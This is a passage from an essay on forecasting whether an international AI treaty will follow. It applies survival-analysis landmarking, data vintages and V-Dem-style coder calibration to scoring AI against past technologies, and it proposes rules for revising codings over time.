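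Attributes may also change because the outcome is already approaching. Andersen and colleagues warn against trusting covariates that change just before the event. Patients often switch medication in the last week or two of life, for instance when they enter a hospice, and a careless analyst might blame the new drugs for their deaths. Similarly, governments might start counting AI chips because they are negotiating a treaty. If the treaty followed a year later, the improved control would look like its cause. Andersen and colleagues suggest that an earlier value of the covariate is sometimes a more plausible predictor. For past technologies, a coder can use scores from several years before the outcome and check whether the forecast changes.

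External attributes avoid this circularity, but a forecaster may still have to predict them. *Survival models and health sequences* (2013) takes the strictest position, counting every variable that evolves over time as part of what the model has to predict, unless its whole course is known at the start. A patient's age is therefore exempt, but air quality has to be predicted even though the patient has no influence on it. For AI, the number of years since its first commercial use is like age. The price of electricity is more like air quality, because a treaty would probably have little effect on it but nobody knows what it will be in 2036.

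### Landmarking

Landmarking avoids forecasting the attributes. The statistician chooses a date, called the landmark, and keeps only the patients who are alive and under observation on that date. She summarizes each patient's history up to then as a fixed score, often just the latest measurement, and fits a simple model that relates these scores to what happened afterwards. A doctor can then use the model for a new patient who has reached the same point.

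A forecaster could do the same with technologies. They would choose a comparable stage in each one's history, drop any technology already covered by a treaty at that stage, and score the rest on what people knew at the time. The outcome would be whether a treaty followed within, say, ten years. They would score AI as of December 2026.

The method assumes that AI will change in roughly the way the past technologies did after their landmarks. It doesn't require AI to stay as it is, because the past technologies' outcomes already include the effects of their later changes. The assumption would be a poor one if AI's barriers were changing much faster than theirs had.

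A fixed score also goes out of date. *Dynamic Predictions with Time-Dependent Covariates in Survival Analysis* (Rizopoulos, Murawska and colleagues, 2013), a study of 285 patients with heart valves made of human tissue, gives the example of a patient who was last measured in year three and needs a prediction from year five. Landmarking uses the year-three value unchanged. A joint model, which describes the measurements and the event together, fits a curve to the patient's measurements, using other patients' records as well, and extends it to year five. Rizopoulos and colleagues find this more sensible biologically, because the body keeps changing between visits.

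A joint model is the medical counterpart of coding AI as a path over time, and it has the same weakness. According to Putter and van Houwelingen, simulations show that joint models make better use of the data when they describe the covariate's course correctly, but may do worse than landmarking when they don't. Forecasters have often been wrong about AI's course, which is a reason to prefer landmarking. However, landmarking works best with many cases. Putter and van Houwelingen illustrate their version with 488 patients with liver cirrhosis, while the treaty example has four technologies. A forecaster with so few cases should probably try both methods, and be suspicious of the results if they differ greatly.

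Choosing a landmark also prevents a mistake that spoiled an early study of heart transplants. As Andersen and colleagues explain, the analysts compared patients who had ever received a transplant with patients who never had. Transplants seemed to prolong life only because patients had to survive long enough to receive one.

Someone who codes technologies on whether their barriers *ever* fell before a treaty could make the same mistake. A technology with an early treaty had little time for its barriers to fall first, while one without a treaty may have had decades. Falling barriers would then seem to prevent treaties even if they had no effect. Scoring every technology at its landmark gives each the same length of time afterwards to get a treaty.

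### Does this bring back the inside view?

A critic could object that the mixture formula brings back the inside view, which analogues are supposed to limit. To choose P(z), the forecaster has to imagine the ways AI could develop and assign each a probability. Someone who wants a high forecast for the treaty can raise the probability that AI stays costly and controllable. The past technologies would then make the result look more objective than it is.

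A forecaster who enters a single score makes the same kind of assumption without writing it down. In the formula, entering 1 for barriers and physical assets in 2036 sets P(z) to 1 for that coding and 0 for all the others. The forecast of 54 percent depends on that certainty. Even keeping today's scores assumes that nothing relevant will change. If the forecaster writes down even odds instead, a colleague who thinks 80 percent is more realistic can substitute it and get a forecast of 46 percent.

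The past technologies still limit the result, because with these two codings the treaty forecast must stay between 15 and 54 percent, whatever probabilities the codings are given. People may also disagree more about P(Y | z), which analogues can inform, than about P(z). Karger and colleagues found this pattern in experts' forecasts of AI's economic effects, but treaties could be different, especially if the experts disagree about barriers.

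Much of the objection still holds. The gap between 15 and 54 percent is wide, and the similarity weights don't help in choosing a point within it. Judgments about AI's future are also unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that expert forecasts of AGI have moved substantially in five years, from mid-century towards the near term. One survey's estimate for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. A distribution based on expert opinion five years ago would probably have given little weight to codings that many forecasters now take seriously.

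A detailed distribution can also suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Four yes-or-no attributes allow 16 codings, so a complete distribution requires 15 separate probabilities, but the treaty example has only four past cases. Two or three codings that differ on the most influential attributes are usually enough.

Forecasters can partly constrain P(z) with another base rate. To estimate whether AI's barriers will fall, they can check how often and how quickly high barriers fell in the past. Vermeer's table has two cases: nuclear technology, which still has high barriers after about eighty years, and the Internet, whose barriers have decreased. Two cases are far too few to support any particular odds, but a longer list should be easier to compile for barriers than for treaties, because every technology costs something to develop, while very few have a treaty that limits who may hold them.

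## When should a coding be revised, and what should happen to the old one?

A coding of AI soon goes out of date if nobody revises it. But a coder who may change any score at any time can keep adjusting until the forecast looks right. Even choosing which day to code can change a score. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag passed the 90-day threshold within a month, so a coder who wanted to enter "high" for barriers could do so by waiting.

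### Reference class tennis, played with scores

*Inside/Outside View* traces the phrase "reference class tennis" to Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson. Similarity weights were supposed to end the stalemate, because nobody has to rule a technology in or out, but the two sides can keep arguing over the scores.

Suppose two people forecast the AI treaty from the same four technologies, with the same formula, and agree that AI is dual use. They can still reach different forecasts using scores that each can defend. The one who expects a treaty scores risk as 1 because *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a potential for catastrophe, physical assets as 1 because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes chips as controllable, and barriers as 1 because training is so expensive. Her forecast is 54 percent. The other, who doubts that there will be a treaty, scores risk as 0.5 because people dispute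 it. He scores barriers as 0, following Makrehchi, and physical assets as 0, following Horowitz and Kahn. His forecast is 13 percent.

Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection informative but not very damaging, because some reference classes are more plausible than others, the spread of results suggests a reasonable range, and readers can see which class someone needs to reach a high or low figure. His own range for the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 is very wide, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Still, the same reply applies to scores. Changing only the first forecaster's barriers score to 0 cuts her forecast from 54 to 27 percent, so the two forecasters should start by arguing about barriers.

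This works when both coding sheets are available to compare. It helps less when one person revises a single sheet over several years, because nobody else sees the overwritten scores.

### Keeping the old numbers

Economists have this problem with official statistics, which governments keep revising. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes a collection of American data as they stood in the middle of each quarter since November 1965. Croushore and Stark call each snapshot a *vintage* and write X(t, s) for the value at time t according to vintage s. For a coding of AI, t would be the date the coding describes and s the date it was made.

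Vintages of the same data can differ a great deal. American business investment grew by 5.7 percent a year in the first half of the 1990s according to the 1995 vintage, but by only 2.7 percent according to the 1999 vintage. Much of the difference came from a new way of adjusting for prices, which had a large effect on the figures for computers.

Economists often test a new forecasting method on revised data, which gives it information that nobody had at the time. Croushore and Stark cite a study of the index of leading indicators, which is meant to predict where the economy is heading. The index predicted industrial production much less accurately with the original data than with the revised data. Testing similarity weights by forecasting from 2015 with a coding of 2015's AI written in 2026 would give the method the same unfair advantage.

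In their own test, though, the choice of vintage made little difference on average. They forecast economic growth a year ahead with a simple model, once from the data available at the time and once from the latest data. The typical error was 2.38 percentage points with the original data and 2.40 with the revised data. The difference was larger within some five-year periods. They also suspect that other kinds of model would be more sensitive to the choice of vintage.

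The choice of which vintage to treat as the truth mattered more. Forecasts made with the original data had a typical error of 2.38 points when judged against the latest figures and 2.80 points when judged against the last figures before the next major revision. Treaty forecasts have a similar problem, because people could later disagree about whether an agreement among three countries counts. The forecaster should settle that when making the forecast.

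Some databases store two dates for every entry, the date a change happened and the date it was recorded. If a customer moves house on 1 March and a clerk hears about it on 20 March, the clerk adds a row with both dates instead of replacing the old address. The company can then look up where the customer lived on 10 March and where it believed she lived on that day. Researchers can do the same for AI if every row of their coding sheet has a described date and a coding date.

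### Making different coders comparable

Storing old scores doesn't make them comparable with new ones, because a new coder may have a different idea of what "high" means. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, has this difficulty on a huge scale. More than 5,000 experts have scored countries on questions such as how violent an election was. Each level of the scale has a written description, but experts still interpret the levels differently. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, explain three ways of detecting this:

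- In *bridge coding*, an expert on one country also scores another. If she is harsher than the second country's own experts, she is probably harsh about the first as well.
- In *overlap coding*, experts on different periods score some of the same years. Those who cover the time before 1900 usually continue to 1920, where their scores can be checked against those of the experts on the modern period.
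- *Anchoring vignettes* are short descriptions of imaginary cases. Everyone who rates a vignette has the same information, so different ratings show that people are using the scale differently.

A statistical model uses these comparisons to estimate where each expert draws the line between levels, then adjusts the scores. V-Dem publishes each adjusted score with a range that should contain the true value about 68 percent of the time. Even with more than 600 people doing it, bridge coding alone does not make countries fully comparable. Some early evidence suggests that rescoring old dates helps. New experts who also scored a few earlier years, such as 1950 and 1975, came closer to the long-serving experts.

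V-Dem issues a numbered version every year, and its team compares the new estimates with the previous ones. The team corrects a factual error whenever it finds a better answer, but it rarely interferes with an expert's judgment, since disagreement is evidence of uncertainty. It has dropped the ratings of fewer than a dozen experts, and it archives even those ratings.

V-Dem is a weaker example for recording reasons because, as the political scientist Seraphine Maerz points out, its experts don't record the facts behind their scores. She proposes that language models draft background notes with references for the experts to check. A small AI coding project can ask its coders to give their reasons in a sentence or two.

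### An AI scale designed for revision

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has created a scale that it intends to update regularly. It rates AI on nine human abilities, including language, problem solving and handling objects. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the ability. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* argues for basing the scale on human abilities because they hardly change, so the scale will still make sense as AI improves.

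The OECD released a trial version of its AI capability ratings in June 2025, but its experts had finalised the ratings in November 2024. *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates all nine capabilities at 2 or 3, with language at 3 and problem solving at 2, and leaves the agents released in 2025 for the next edition.

The first update was due at the beginning of 2026. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* listed keeping the indicators up to date as a priority for that year, but the team does not seem to have published new ratings by December. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses the indicators and considers evidence up to October 2025, but its table of AI's current scores describes late 2024. The table's title includes that date. Without it, a reader could think the scores described AI in February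 2026, when the paper came out. The OECD (2026) has also used the indicators to measure how exposed different occupations are to AI, and anyone who relies on that measure should check the date of the ratings behind it.

It is hard to guess what an update would show. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which makes a 2 for problem solving look very outdated. But a higher score also depends on reliability. Language models missed a 3 partly because they made things up, and one proof wouldn't show whether they have stopped.

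The next edition may also change the scale. In the trial version, AI has to stop making things up to reach level 5 for knowledge, but a related skill, critically evaluating what it knows, is at level 3 for critical thinking. The OECD says it may need to harmonise these levels. If it moved the knowledge requirement down to level 3, AI's score could fall from 3 to 2 without AI getting any worse. Rating the AI of November 2024 again on the new scale would show that the drop came from the change in scale.

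### A procedure for revising codings

These practices suggest six rules for a project that codes AI repeatedly:

1. **Fix the definitions first.** Each attribute needs a rule for every score, such as a cost above which barriers are "high". Coders should agree on the rules before they see how the scores affect the forecast.
2. **Choose review dates and triggers in advance.** Reviews might take place every June and December, with an extra one after certain events.
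3. **Score the old date again.** At each review, at least some coders should score AI as it is now and as it was at the previous review.
4. **Apply new definitions to the analogues too.** Otherwise AI may seem to move away from them only because its coder has become stricter.
5. **Write down the reason for each change.** The entry should say whether AI changed, the coder learned something or the definition changed.
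6. **Keep every vintage.** Each forecast should be judged with the scores its author used, and a new coding should produce a new forecast, not alter the old one.

The triggers for a review should include events that could move a score in either direction. For barriers, they might include a newcomer releasing the world's best model, which could lower the score, and a large developer giving up because of the cost, which could raise it. A coder who watches only for newcomers will tend to lower the score. A trigger should start a review without dictating its result, and a forecast that looks wrong should never be a trigger.

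An annual review may be too slow for AI. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, added interim updates for this reason. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* announced the first update and explained that reasoning models had gone from a recent development to an everyday tool since the 2025 edition.

The treaty example shows why rescoring the analogues matters. Suppose a coder decides that only an effort on the scale of a government project deserves a 1 for barriers, and lowers the 2025 frontier's score to 0.5. The forecast falls from 45 to 29 percent. But under the stricter rule, nuclear technology keeps its 1 and the Internet's 0.5 should probably become 0, which brings the forecast to 33 percent.

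Vignettes would be easy to add. Coders could score an imaginary technology that a university laboratory can copy within a year for $5 million. If one coder enters 0 for barriers and another enters 0.5, they should discuss the definition of barriers before scoring AI.

Even with these rules, people can still disagree about which attributes to include and where to set the thresholds. A definition may also go out of date, just as a score can. For instance, American statisticians switched their main measure of output from gross national product to gross domestic product around the start of 1992. When a definition has to change, coders can use both the old and new versions for one review, so that readers can see how much of the difference in scores comes from the wording.

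### One record, filled in

Here is what a record for barriers might look like. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attribute | High barriers to competing in development |
| Definition | What a company with no leading model would have to spend to release the world's best one. Over $1 billion: 1. From $100 million to $1 billion: 0.5. Less: 0. |
| Referent | Near-term frontier systems |
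| Coding date | 5 December 2026 |
| Described date | End of 2028 |
| Score | 1 |
| Range | 0.5 to 1 |
| Reason | Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to cost over $1 billion by 2027, and You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. The range extends to 0.5 because better algorithms could make training much cheaper. |
| Next review | 1 June 2027, or sooner if a newcomer releases the best model or a leading developer gives up because of cost |

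The definition is about leading the field, so the short delay before open-weight models catch up doesn't lower the score. The target date belongs with the forecast, because forecasts with different deadlines can use the same record. If AI's other scores match those for the 2025 frontier, the range of 0.5 to 1 corresponds to treaty forecasts of 29 to 45 percent.

Suppose that in May 2027 a newcomer spends $600 million and releases the world's best model. This triggers a review, and the coder adds two rows.

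| Coding date | Described date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | End of 2028 | 1 |
| May 2027 | End of 2028 | 0.5 |
| May 2027 | End of 2026 | 1 |

The first two rows describe the same date, so the coder's expectations have changed. The third row makes it less likely that she has just become stricter, because she still considers the barriers of 2026 high. If she had given 2026 a 0.5 as well, she would need to work out whether her standard had changed or she had misjudged the barriers before. Her December forecast of 45 percent stays in the file next to the new one of 29 percent.

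### The cost, and a simpler rule for a single forecast

Reconstructing old data is slow. Croushore and Stark had been collecting theirs for eight years, partly because old publications often omitted revision dates. Saving a dated copy of a coding sheet takes seconds, so it makes sense to save one of every version, starting with the first.

Reviews take longer, but they are still practical for a small project. With four attributes and three coders, scoring AI at both the old and new dates takes 24 judgments, or four hours at ten minutes each. If the definitions have changed and the coders also have to score four analogues, the total rises to 72 judgments, or twelve hours.

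This work is most useful to a forecaster who makes many forecasts that resolve within a few years. Someone who estimates the chance of one treaty by 2035 will get only one result, which is very little evidence of whether the codings were good, so review dates, bridge coders and vignettes would be excessive.

A simpler rule is to write down and date the scores before calculating any weights, preferably with a second person scoring AI without knowing which past technologies had the outcome. The forecaster then recalculates the result using the main alternative for each disputed score, publishes all the results and does not revise the scores afterwards. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reports similar advice that Kahneman passed on, as he understood it, from Bent Flyvbjerg, an expert on reference class forecasting at Oxford, which was to try more than one reference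 class and think harder if the results disagree. Forecasts of 13 and 54 percent for the same treaty clearly disagree. If the forecaster later decides to update the estimate, the dated score sheet can serve as the first vintage.
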